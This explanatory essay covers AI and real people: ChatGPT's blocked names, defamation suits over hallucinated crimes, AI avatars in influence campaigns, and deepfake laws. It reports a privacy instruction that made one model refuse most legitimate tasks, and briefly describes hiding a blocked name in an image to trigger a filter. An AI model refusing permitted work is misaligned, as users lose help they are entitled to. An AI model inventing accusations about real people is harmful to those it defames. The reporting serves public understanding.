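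Instructions that prevent identification can make a model worse at legitimate work, and how much worse depends partly on the model. Some of the requests Ko and colleagues tested named a target, such as a customer who might be posting anonymous reviews to raise a product's rating. When they added a privacy instruction to these requests, Claude 4.5 almost stopped identifying people, but its score for completing the user's task fell from 0.99 to 0.45. GPT-5 also identified almost nobody, but its score fell only from 0.87 to 0.82.

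Anthropic exempts journalism, authorised security research and legal research from its surveillance rules, as long as the user is not pursuing a prohibited purpose. This distinction makes sense for people who review accounts, because they can look at a customer's conduct over several months. A model in a single conversation can rely only on what the user says, so a stalker can claim to be a reporter.

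A chatbot can often help without naming anyone. It can tell the journalist that the fifty accounts post at the same times and reuse the same sentences, which is what readers need to know about the campaign. It can give the worried sister a crisis line number and explain how to alert the website, whose staff may be able to contact the writer. Neither answer requires the chatbot to decide whether the user is honest. Some journalists will still need a name, for example to show that a minister's aide runs the accounts. They would have to find it another way or through a special arrangement with the AI company.

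## ChatGPT's blocked names and false statements about real people

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Any reply that was about to include it stopped with an error message, and the conversation ended. According to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*, the names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, triggered the same error. Users soon found that the names Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza did too.

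Some users suspected a conspiracy. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a theory about a Chechen member of Islamic State who had used the name David Mayer as an alias. OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. It lifted that block within about a week, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). OpenAI did not explain why it had blocked the other names.

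Two of the men had an obvious grievance, though. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, citing a nonexistent Washington Post article. Hood and Turley complained about false answers, whereas a chatbot that unmasks an anonymous writer harms her by answering correctly.

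### How a name filter works

A fixed name filter compares a model's output with a list of names and stops the reply if it finds a match. It does not assess the reply's statements about the person.

One user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, and the conversation still ended. The name appeared in its normal order only in the answer, so OpenAI's filter must have checked the answer. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its API had no trouble with the names, which means the filter was part of ChatGPT and not the models themselves.

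Such a filter is cheap and quick to install, which matters to a company with a legal deadline, such as the 28 days Hood gave OpenAI. It also works the same way every time, so its errors are predictable, and users cannot turn it off by arguing with the chatbot.

**Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it.** If 200 people are called David Mayer, only one has complained, and users mention all 200 equally often, then 199 of every 200 blocks concern the wrong person, a precision of 0.5%. As Ars Technica points out, a teacher with a pupil of that name could not get help sorting a class list.

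A filter for "Jonathan Turley" will probably let through "Jon Turley" or a misspelling unless someone adds each variant to the list. Every added variant blocks more people who share the name.

**Blocking a name misses replies that describe a person without naming them.** A user could ask about the Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI and get a reply that repeats the false bribery story without using the name "Brian Hood".

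Even when the filter blocks the right person, it blocks true statements along with false ones. While ChatGPT could not write Hood's name, it could not tell anyone that he had exposed the misconduct. People can also exploit the filter. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could perhaps have kept ChatGPT from reading a page in the same way.

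A narrower filter could block a name only when it appears with a particular accusation. For example, a second model could check each reply that mentions Brian Hood and block only those that describe him as a convicted criminal. This would still allow the true story about him and most replies about other people with the same name, but it would catch only accusations that somebody had already reported.

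Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* explains the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance legal threats. That explanation fits Hood, but Turley had not sued, and ChatGPT would still write the name of Mark Walters, who had sued.

### Why Mark Walters lost

Defamation law lets people claim compensation for false statements that damage their reputation. Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia over what ChatGPT told one journalist, Frederick Riehl.

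Riehl was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. He pasted parts of the foundation's complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after Riehl tried several more times, it produced a summary. According to this summary, the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from the foundation. Riehl established within an hour and a half that this was false.

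In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output for fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not read the document, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and Riehl himself did not believe the claim.
2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth.
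3. He admitted that the output had done him no damage. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to invent facts was itself negligent. The court answered that that standard would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful the developer had been.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the case so weak that it settles little. Goldman also notes that if a general warning about errors is enough to defeat a claim, no such lawsuit can succeed, and that if courts measure care by the industry's standard, OpenAI largely sets the standard courts apply to it. The first ground also depends heavily on who was reading. Riehl was familiar with the lawsuit and with how ChatGPT behaves, but a landlord who asks about a prospective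 tenant may not be familiar with either the facts or the tool.

### A false murder conviction in Norway

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. He has never been accused of a crime. But he does live in Norway with three sons, his home town is Trondheim, and the age gap ChatGPT gave for the two boys was close to the real one.

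A model builds its answer from words that are likely to follow one another, even when it has seen little or nothing about the person. The reply described Holmen as someone who "gained attention due to a tragic event". Private people are usually named in the news because of an accident or a crime, which may be why the model described one.

In March 2025 noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint for Holmen with Norway's data protection authority. It relied on the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct mistakes. Under the GDPR, Holmen avoids some of the obstacles Walters faced, because he does not have to prove negligence or lost income. Holmen is also the only reader of the answer whom noyb mentions, which would seriously weaken a defamation suit, because a defamatory statement must reach somebody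 else.

Holmen had first complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. OpenAI later told the BBC that the case concerned an older version of ChatGPT (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). noyb wants the data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the output, retrain the model to be accurate about Holmen, and pay a fine. noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026. Ireland's regulator has taken the lead, and the last entry in the record dates from June 2025.

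### Two lawsuits against Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, lost customers who had read a false claim on Google that the state's attorney general had sued it over deceptive sales. The claim appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's models write above its search results. Google's search suggestions also included a settlement when people typed the company's name. Executives tried and failed to correct the error with Google's own tools, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025).

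Wolf River sued in March 2025. It alleges that Google cited numerous sources, none of which contained the claim. One customer cancelled a contract worth $150,000, and Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the plaintiff has concrete losses and does not appear to be a public figure. Google tried to move the case to federal court but applied too late, and a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts in January 2026.

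Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta after its AI falsely claimed that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct over the Capitol riot, and they settled. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements, including invented accusations of rape and a shooting. Because he is a public figure, he must prove actual malice.

Starbuck's main advantage over Walters is that he had complained. He alleges that he alerted Google on X in December 2023 and that its legal department received letters from him in July and August 2025. All 22 statements came after those letters. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams 2026), the judge denied Google's request to dismiss the case on July 24, so both sides can now gather evidence. She ruled that ignored warnings might show that people at Google knew the statements were false. She also refused to rely on Google's disclaimers, because nothing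 in the record showed which users had seen them.

At this stage a Delaware judge decides only whether a claim is possible, so Starbuck could still lose. Adams even accepted, for now, Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. The chatbot could easily have made up that number, as it did the convictions, so Starbuck will need better evidence at trial.

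### Statements "of and concerning" a person

Adams lists five elements of defamation in Delaware. One is that the statement refers to the plaintiff, which American lawyers call the "of and concerning" requirement. Google did not contest this element, since its AI had used Starbuck's name.

The test depends on whom readers would understand the statement to mean, so a name isn't necessary and may not be enough. A false story about "the Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI" is about Hood even without his name. A bare statement that a David Mayer once robbed a bank could refer to any of hundreds of men, and might give none of them a legal claim. The murder story about Holmen included his home town and three sons, which made it much clearer that he was the person described.

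An AI system can make a false statement about someone by attributing to them a fact about another person with a similar name. Jeffery Battle, an Air Force veteran, sued Microsoft because an AI summary in its search engine Bing had merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had been imprisoned in the United States for seditious conspiracy. In October 2024 a federal court sent the dispute to arbitration, and BCLP's *AI and Your Business Libel Risks* warns that the public may never learn the outcome.

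Members of a large group usually cannot sue over a falsehood about the group, because readers cannot tell which members it describes. Members of a small group sometimes can. In *Neiman-Marcus v. Lait*, a 1952 case about a book that insulted the staff of a department store, a federal court let 15 of the store's 25 salesmen sue but not 30 of its 382 saleswomen. By the same reasoning, the two Muslim teachers at the village school might be able to sue over a lie that mentioned them only as a group.

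The same error rate can therefore lead to very different legal results. Suppose that a chatbot gives 1 million answers about people in a week and that 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, contain a false accusation:

| Whom the 1,000 false answers accuse | Who may have a claim | What one complaint can fix |
|---|---|---|
| A different named person each time | Up to 1,000 people | One error in 1,000 |
| The same person every time | One person | All 1,000 |
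| The members of a large religion | Usually nobody | Nothing, because no member can sue |

A company that measures only its average error rate cannot tell whether 1,000 false answers concern 1,000 different people, one person or a religion. If they concern 1,000 people, most of those people will never hear about it, since each answer reached a single user. The company knows that it will wrong about 1,000 people but not which ones, and under the Georgia court's reasoning that general knowledge does not make it negligent. If they all concern one person, the company knows what to correct once she complains, and it will find any later false answers about her harder to defend. If they concern a religion, they may make millions of believers a little less trusted, but defamation law offers those believers no remedy.

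### How often models get people wrong

OpenAI tests its models' knowledge of people with PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts. Its April 2025 system card for the models o3 and o4-mini gives these results:

| Model | Correct | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 but also invented twice as many answers, because it made more claims overall. Counting only correct answers would reward a model for guessing. OpenAI has since replaced these models several times, so the figures are weak evidence about ChatGPT today. They also do not measure how often the models defame people, since a wrong birthplace counts as much as an invented crime. A test built from published facts does not cover people like Holmen, about whom almost nothing is public.

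Checking whether ChatGPT makes false statements about a private person takes many attempts. In TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025), reporters asked ChatGPT about Holmen twice. The first time it found nothing, and the second time it described him as a musician whose albums include "Honky Tonk Inferno". If ChatGPT still produced the murder story in one answer out of 1,000, two attempts would miss it 99.8% of the time, and a tester would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Measuring how often ChatGPT confuses people who share a name would take a different test, using pairs of real namesakes and details that are true of only one of them.

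### Citations, refusals and corrections

A chatbot that searches the web before it answers can rely on pages about a person instead of word patterns from its training. noyb accepts that ChatGPT has probably become less likely to tell the murder story since OpenAI added search. But people have sued over at least three kinds of error in systems like Google's AI Overviews, which draw on search results and link to sources.

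The page an AI system cites may not contain the claim. Wolf River and James Keene both allege this. Keene is a former FBI operative whose undercover work in a prison inspired the television series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI Overviews credited Wikipedia with the false claim that he is serving a life sentence. A judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026.

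The cited page may be about somebody else, as in Battle's case. A Munich court held Google liable after AI Overviews attributed other companies' dubious business practices to two German publishers. *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google will appeal.

An AI summary may also claim more than its source does. The US securities regulator accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud. He settled without admitting it, and the court found only that he had failed to register an offering. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), Google's and X's AI tools presented the fraud as a court finding. The article counts his suits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in the United States.

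Software could check each sentence against the page it cites. This would catch an invented lawsuit and perhaps Grybniak's missing verdict. It would miss the error about Battle, because the linked page did support the sentence about prison. To catch that error, the software would also have to compare details such as birth date, home town and career before treating two pages as being about the same person. Leaving the check to readers is risky, because a link makes a claim look verified whether or not anyone opens it. The customers who left Wolf River evidently believed an AI Overview, though Google argued in an Illinois case in January 2026 that its disclaimers mean ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts (Law360's *Google* (2026)).

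Refusing to discuss private people would have protected Holmen. But it would also stop users from checking a plumber's qualifications or finding out what a chatbot tells others about them. The company would also have to decide who counts as private, a kind of judgement that OpenAI's Joanne Jang wanted to avoid for images. A better rule would depend on evidence. If the chatbot found no reliable page about the person, it would tell the user so, as ChatGPT did on TechCrunch's first attempt. The company could be stricter about accusations of crime or sexual misconduct than about a birthplace, because a false accusation usually does more harm.

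Correction on request relies on the victim to discover the error, much like OpenAI's opt-out list for images. It also requires more judgement than an opt-out, because the company has to find out who is asking and whether the statement is true. A person can refuse to appear in a picture without giving a reason, but a convicted fraudster should not be able to remove mention of his conviction by complaining about it.

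It then has to make the correction work. A language model has no entry for Holmen that an engineer could edit, so the company must retrain the model, add a filter or change the sources it draws on. Google's experience suggests that a complaint alone achieves little. In the Munich case, a search still returned a similar answer after the publishers sent a formal warning, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Starbuck and Keene both allege that false statements continued after they complained.

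A complaint is still worth making, since a company that repeats a false statement after being told about it may be doing so knowingly. Google also has an easy remedy that a chatbot lacks, which is to switch off the AI summary for searches on one company's name and leave the ordinary list of links. This would barely inconvenience anyone looking for a solar installer.

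## Invented people in political influence campaigns

When a chatbot invents a crime about a real person, that person can complain, and the company then knows what to correct. No such complaint is possible when the person is invented too. In April 2026, The New York Times published Tiffany Hsu's investigation of social media accounts that presented realistic AI-generated men and women as ordinary supporters of Donald Trump.

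The videos looked like clips that people film of themselves. A blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court each told viewers that anyone who supported Trump had just made a friend. All three posts had the same ungrammatical caption. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026) reprints the full article, which gives these counts:

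| Who searched | Where | Accounts found |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, from January | TikTok | At least 304 |
| Governance and Responsible AI Lab, Purdue University | TikTok, Instagram and Facebook | About a dozen more |
| Eric Nelson of Alethea, a company that investigates digital threats | YouTube | 9 more |

Many of the accounts were clearly linked. Clusters of them shared captions, profile pictures and sound effects, and the same characters appeared on different accounts. At least 13 had the same bio, with the same mistakes. One avatar (an artificial presenter) spoke with a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts and with an American accent the next day. She gained more than 51,000 followers, and Trump reposted her content.

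Some posts had more than 500,000 views. Bots may have inflated the figures, but the comments suggested that many viewers took the avatars for real people. The investigation did not measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind or establish who ran the accounts. TikTok reviewed all 304, found no sign of a covert influence operation and concluded that spammers were trying to attract engagement. OECD's *AI-Generated Avatars Spread Pro-Trump Disinformation Ahead of US Midterms* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, instead presents the manipulation of public opinion as fact. TikTok had far more data about the accounts, but viewers who believe that the woman at the racetrack is real are misled even if the poster only wanted engagement.

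Such accounts are cheap to run. Zuhair Lakhani, whose company Doublespeed sells AI influencers to advertisers, estimated that each post cost $1 to $3. One account that the newspaper followed from early February posted 37 videos. If all 304 accounts had posted that many, the videos would have cost about $11,000 to $34,000 in total.

### Why the usual checks find nothing

A name filter can't catch an invented avatar, because the avatar's name doesn't refer to a real person. If the creator starts from a written description, there is no uploaded photo for a classifier to inspect. YouTube's likeness detection looks for people who have enrolled, but an invented person can't enrol, and nobody can give or refuse consent for her. Some companies also sell avatars modelled on paid actors, and a video made with one of these can pass even a strict consent check because the actor did agree.

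Before image generators, fake personas often had a victim, the person whose photo was used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Dr Manuel Godsin", a supposed academic with 53 articles online, many of them in African news outlets. His photo matched one on the old profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The student could have complained, and a face search could have exposed the fraud, but a generated portrait removes both risks.

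A single video may also break no rule on political content. The woman at the racetrack makes no false claim about a candidate or voting. The Model Spec's rule on targeted persuasion doesn't apply, since she addresses everybody. Sora 2's filters caught about 95% of the unsafe political videos in OpenAI's tests, but a video of a cheerful fan would probably not have counted as unsafe. A film-maker could request the same clip for a comedy about an election.

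The deception begins when somebody posts the clip from an account that presents her as real. Meta requires users to disclose photorealistic AI content, so posting the clip on Instagram or Facebook without a label would break its rules. But Meta can enforce this only if it recognises the clip as artificial, which it admits can be difficult.

### How companies find a campaign

Companies therefore examine accounts instead of single outputs. OpenAI's investigators focus on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", according to the company's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). An investigation may begin with an automated alert or an outside tip. Investigators then look for other accounts with the same instructions, servers or working hours, and search social media for posts that match the generated text. If they find a campaign, they ban the accounts and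 share web addresses and usernames with other companies.

One shared trait is weak evidence that the same people run two accounts. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 10,000 chance of using the same caption. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so about 50 million pairs would match by accident. If investigators also require a second, equally rare and unrelated match, about 5,000 accidental pairs remain, and requiring a third leaves fewer than one. Real supporters copy one another's slogans, though, so these traits are rarely unrelated, and a shared server or an odd spelling mistake is better evidence than a shared opinion.

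Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations, including one traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The agency used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites with invented journalists. It paired each site with an account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts, many with AI-generated portraits, posted comments. The sites looked independent but ran on a shared system. On September 11, 2025, they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

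The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Anthropic placed the network in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to rate how far influence campaigns spread. The scale runs from One, a single community on one platform, to Six, and Category Four means that mainstream media have picked up the material. A high rating does not show that anyone believed the message.

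OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a second case, with invented people much like the Trump supporters. Users who were probably in China had ChatGPT write comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The comments blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and often appeared beside links to real news stories. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the network's own accounts.

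Many real Americans make the same complaint about data centres, so a fact-checker would have had little to object to. The fraud was about who was speaking. OpenAI relies on data centres, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting the complaint, but its evidence about the accounts, such as prompts in Chinese and hidden locations, does not depend on whether the complaint is right.

According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), an Iranian operation created seven fake authors and placed almost 100 articles under their names with small outlets, including at least 21 in the Middle East Monitor. OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

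The most visible consequence came from Russian operatives who posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine. Polish coverage of one event, which featured the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera, prompted a Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. This shows that impersonation can influence what a politician says, but one reaction does not show a change in public opinion. In internal reports, the operatives had also taken credit for events they did not cause, so their accounts of success are poor evidence.

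### What the companies cannot see

An AI company sees the request but often can't track what happens to the result. Anthropic writes that it can no longer see an operation once the campaign is live. A social network can see who posts a video but not who ordered it.

An operator may even spread requests across accounts and companies. A man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines, 300 invented news stories and 1,500 image descriptions. His software requested these in fixed batches, which works out to about 100 batches, or an average of three or four per account. Claude did not generate images, so he probably took the descriptions to another company's model. That company would have received the image requests without the false stories the images were meant to illustrate.

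Operators can also switch tools. In Kenya, Anthropic found a network only because OpenAI had warned it about a user who kept returning after being banned. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. OpenAI acknowledges that the user's later reports suggested the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also described using locally installed Chinese models, where no outside company can monitor requests or close an account.

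Attribution is often uncertain. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, which users in Russia promoted with ChatGPT. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. Some real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not determine whether they knew about the users in Russia. The website stayed online and kept publishing after OpenAI's bans, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

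Open, lawful campaigns can look almost the same as covert ones from outside. Bensinger and Thompson (2026), in *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, identified more than 100 people whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living. One of them, "Drew", posed as a struggling young man near Dallas and complained about prices. He was from Utah and later admitted that he did not live in Texas. One of his videos had nearly 3 million views. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, describes a business in which human performers read nearly identical AI-written attacks on Democrats to audiences of millions.

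Drew has a real face and presumably agreed to appear, but his audience was still misled about who he was and why he was speaking. A detector that looks for repeated scripts might flag him and the Trump avatars, but it might also flag a trade union whose members all post the same appeal. Only the union's posts would be honest, and that can't be determined from the repeated wording. This kind of deception existed before AI, but AI makes it much cheaper. At $30 a post, 11,248 videos with human performers would cost about $337,000, at least ten times as much as the avatars.

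The threat reports probably also give a misleading picture of how well such campaigns work. Companies often catch campaigns before they have an audience, and careless operators are easier to catch. The low view counts therefore come from campaigns that failed to stay hidden.

### Whether mass persuasion changes minds

Experiments provide strong evidence that AI-written arguments can persuade readers. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested propaganda articles on 8,221 Americans. Of those who had not read an article, 24.4% agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read a version by GPT-3, a model that was already old at the time.

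Conversations with a chatbot can move voters more than campaign advertisements do. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate in the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of typical campaign advertisements in earlier elections. The one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

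Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, with almost 77,000 participants in Britain. Their most persuasive setup shifted opinions by about 16 points, but about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. These results may not apply to the Trump avatars, whose short clips were neither conversations nor detailed arguments.

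Propaganda may have smaller effects in ordinary life than in these experiments. The participants had to pay attention, whereas a TikTok user can swipe past, and the app will often show pro-Trump videos to people who already like Trump. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied Russia's fake Twitter accounts in the 2016 American election by combining a survey of 1,496 people with data on what those people could have seen. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and they found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in opinions or voting.

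That result makes a large effect unlikely, but a small one would be nearly impossible to detect. Suppose that a campaign moves the average voter by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, and that answers have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 30 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual level of statistical significance, each of the two groups in an experiment would need this many people:

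n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1.4 million

A shift that small could still matter in a very close election. The videos may also cause harm beyond changing votes. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that teaches people about AI, told The New York Times that the flood of pro-Trump videos seemed designed to create a false impression of majority opinion. People who get that impression could keep their own views but become less willing to voice them. Viewers who learn about the avatars may also start to dismiss real supporters as fakes. None of the experiments above measured either effect.

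The evidence therefore does not show that these campaigns change many people's minds, or that they are harmless. It favours rules that prohibit deception, such as Anthropic's ban on fake personas, because a company can enforce them without proving that anyone changed their vote.

### Labels and provenance data

The usual remedy for invented people is to tell viewers that they are looking at AI, either with a visible label or with provenance data that lets a platform's software add the label automatically. When VentureBeat asked about the Trump avatars at the launch of a new image generator in April, OpenAI emphasised its metadata, monitoring and policies against election interference, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 is here and it does multilingual text* (2026).

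Labels help more here than they do with sexual deepfakes, because a clearly labelled avatar is no longer presented as a real voter. But none of the accounts that the newspaper reviewed carried such a label. Operators have an incentive to remove evidence of AI use. Some of those Anthropic caught had deleted metadata from their files, and an Iranian opposition network hid that its "average Iranians" were AI-generated. Platforms also often fail to label AI content that nobody has tried to disguise. In 2025 the publication Indicator uploaded 516 AI-made posts to major platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them.

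When a platform labels only some AI videos, viewers learn little about the rest. Suppose that half the videos in a feed come from AI, and that the platform labels 30% of these and none of the real ones. Of every 100 videos, 85 have no label, and 35 of those are artificial. An unlabelled video therefore has a 41% chance of being artificial, compared with 50% for the whole feed. If the platform labelled 90% of the AI videos, the chance would fall to 9%, and viewers could sensibly rely on the missing label. Until then, some viewers may trust unlabelled fakes more than they did before labelling began.

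Labels that do appear have modest effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points. Labeling them as AI-written made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten participants believed the labels. This is not necessarily a failure, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it. A label might weaken the Trump avatars more, because they offered hardly any argument and their appeal depends on seeming to be real people.

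Video can also mislead people who know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants deepfakes of people admitting to wrongdoing. Some continued to rely on a video when judging guilt even after reading and believing a warning that it was fake.

Labels can also hurt honest users. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. A small charity that labels its avatar video on how to register to vote could lose some of its audience's trust, while a propagandist who omits the label avoids that loss unless the platform catches him.

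An AI label would also not cover Drew, whose face was real. A notice naming whoever pays for an account would cover both him and the woman at the racetrack, but a platform can display one only if it knows who is paying. The newspaper and the experts it consulted could not find out who was paying for the 304 TikTok accounts.

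## Laws on intimate deepfakes compared with laws on election deepfakes

Companies wrote most of the rules described so far and can change them whenever they like, but legislators have also begun to regulate deepfakes. Some laws protect people shown naked or in a sexual act, and others protect voters from fakes about candidates. American judges have been harder on the election laws, although two Minnesota cases complicate that pattern.

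### The Take It Down Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* became law on May 19, 2025. It made publishing intimate images of people online a federal crime in many circumstances and required platforms to remove them.

The Act defines an identifiable individual as someone who appears at least partly in the image and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic is shown with it. A unique birthmark counts as a distinguishing characteristic, so cropping out the head doesn't necessarily protect the publisher. But a nude of an invented person captioned with a real person's name probably falls outside the definition, because the real person doesn't appear in the image. A fake must also look authentic to a reasonable person, which rules out cartoons.

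To convict someone of publishing a fake of an adult, prosecutors have to show four things:

1. The person depicted did not consent to the publication.
2. She had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
3. The image does not concern a matter of public interest.
4. The publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three years for fakes of children. In cases involving children, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant intended to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse somebody sexually.

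Consent must be an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from fraud and coercion. Consent to creating an image does not count as consent to publishing it.

Platforms had a year to set up a removal process, so this duty has applied since May 19, 2026. The person depicted, or a representative, sends a signed notice that identifies the image, states in good faith that its publication was not consensual, and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. A cropped repost may need a new notice.

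Under the Act, the crime and the removal duty both apply only once an image is published, so neither covers an image that stays in a private chat with an image generator. The removal duty applies mainly to sites that host user posts, and it excludes email.

Enforcement is at an early stage. The first conviction, in April 2026, involved someone in Ohio who had used AI, according to LeoDex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May. Since September it has asked victims to report platforms that miss the deadline, according to its guide *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

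Victims depend on these authorities because the Act does not expressly let them sue. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an analysis from the National Association of Attorneys General, notes that a 2022 law lets victims sue over genuine images, but that its application to fakes is unsettled. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would settle the question. Under the Senate's text, *S. 1837*, a fake counts as a forgery even if it is labeled as fake. This makes sense because the harm does not depend on deception.

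### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The EU regulates the AI tool, so its ban can apply before anyone publishes a deepfake. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The official text on EUR-Lex forbids marketing or using an AI system that produces realistic pictures, video, sound or comparable material showing the intimate parts of an "identifiable natural person", or showing such a person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies to systems that do this "without that person's freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant.

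A company that offers an AI system breaks the rule if the system is intended to make such images. It also breaks the rule if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can obtain them without significant technical modification, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A developer would therefore have a good defence if somebody substantially retrained its open-weight model to produce nudes.

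*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' explanations, which guide courts but do not bind them. The explanations list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs, detecting abuse and handling complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The company must also fix weaknesses it observes or others report.

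The legislators gave no figure for how large a reduction is enough. Even Sora 2's filters missed a few sexual videos of real people in OpenAI's tests, so a regulator would have to decide how many misses are acceptable, and that number may change as competitors improve.

The explanations call for tools intended to produce intimate images to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. Something like the live recording that Sora required for enrolment might meet that standard, but a ticked box would hardly be enough.

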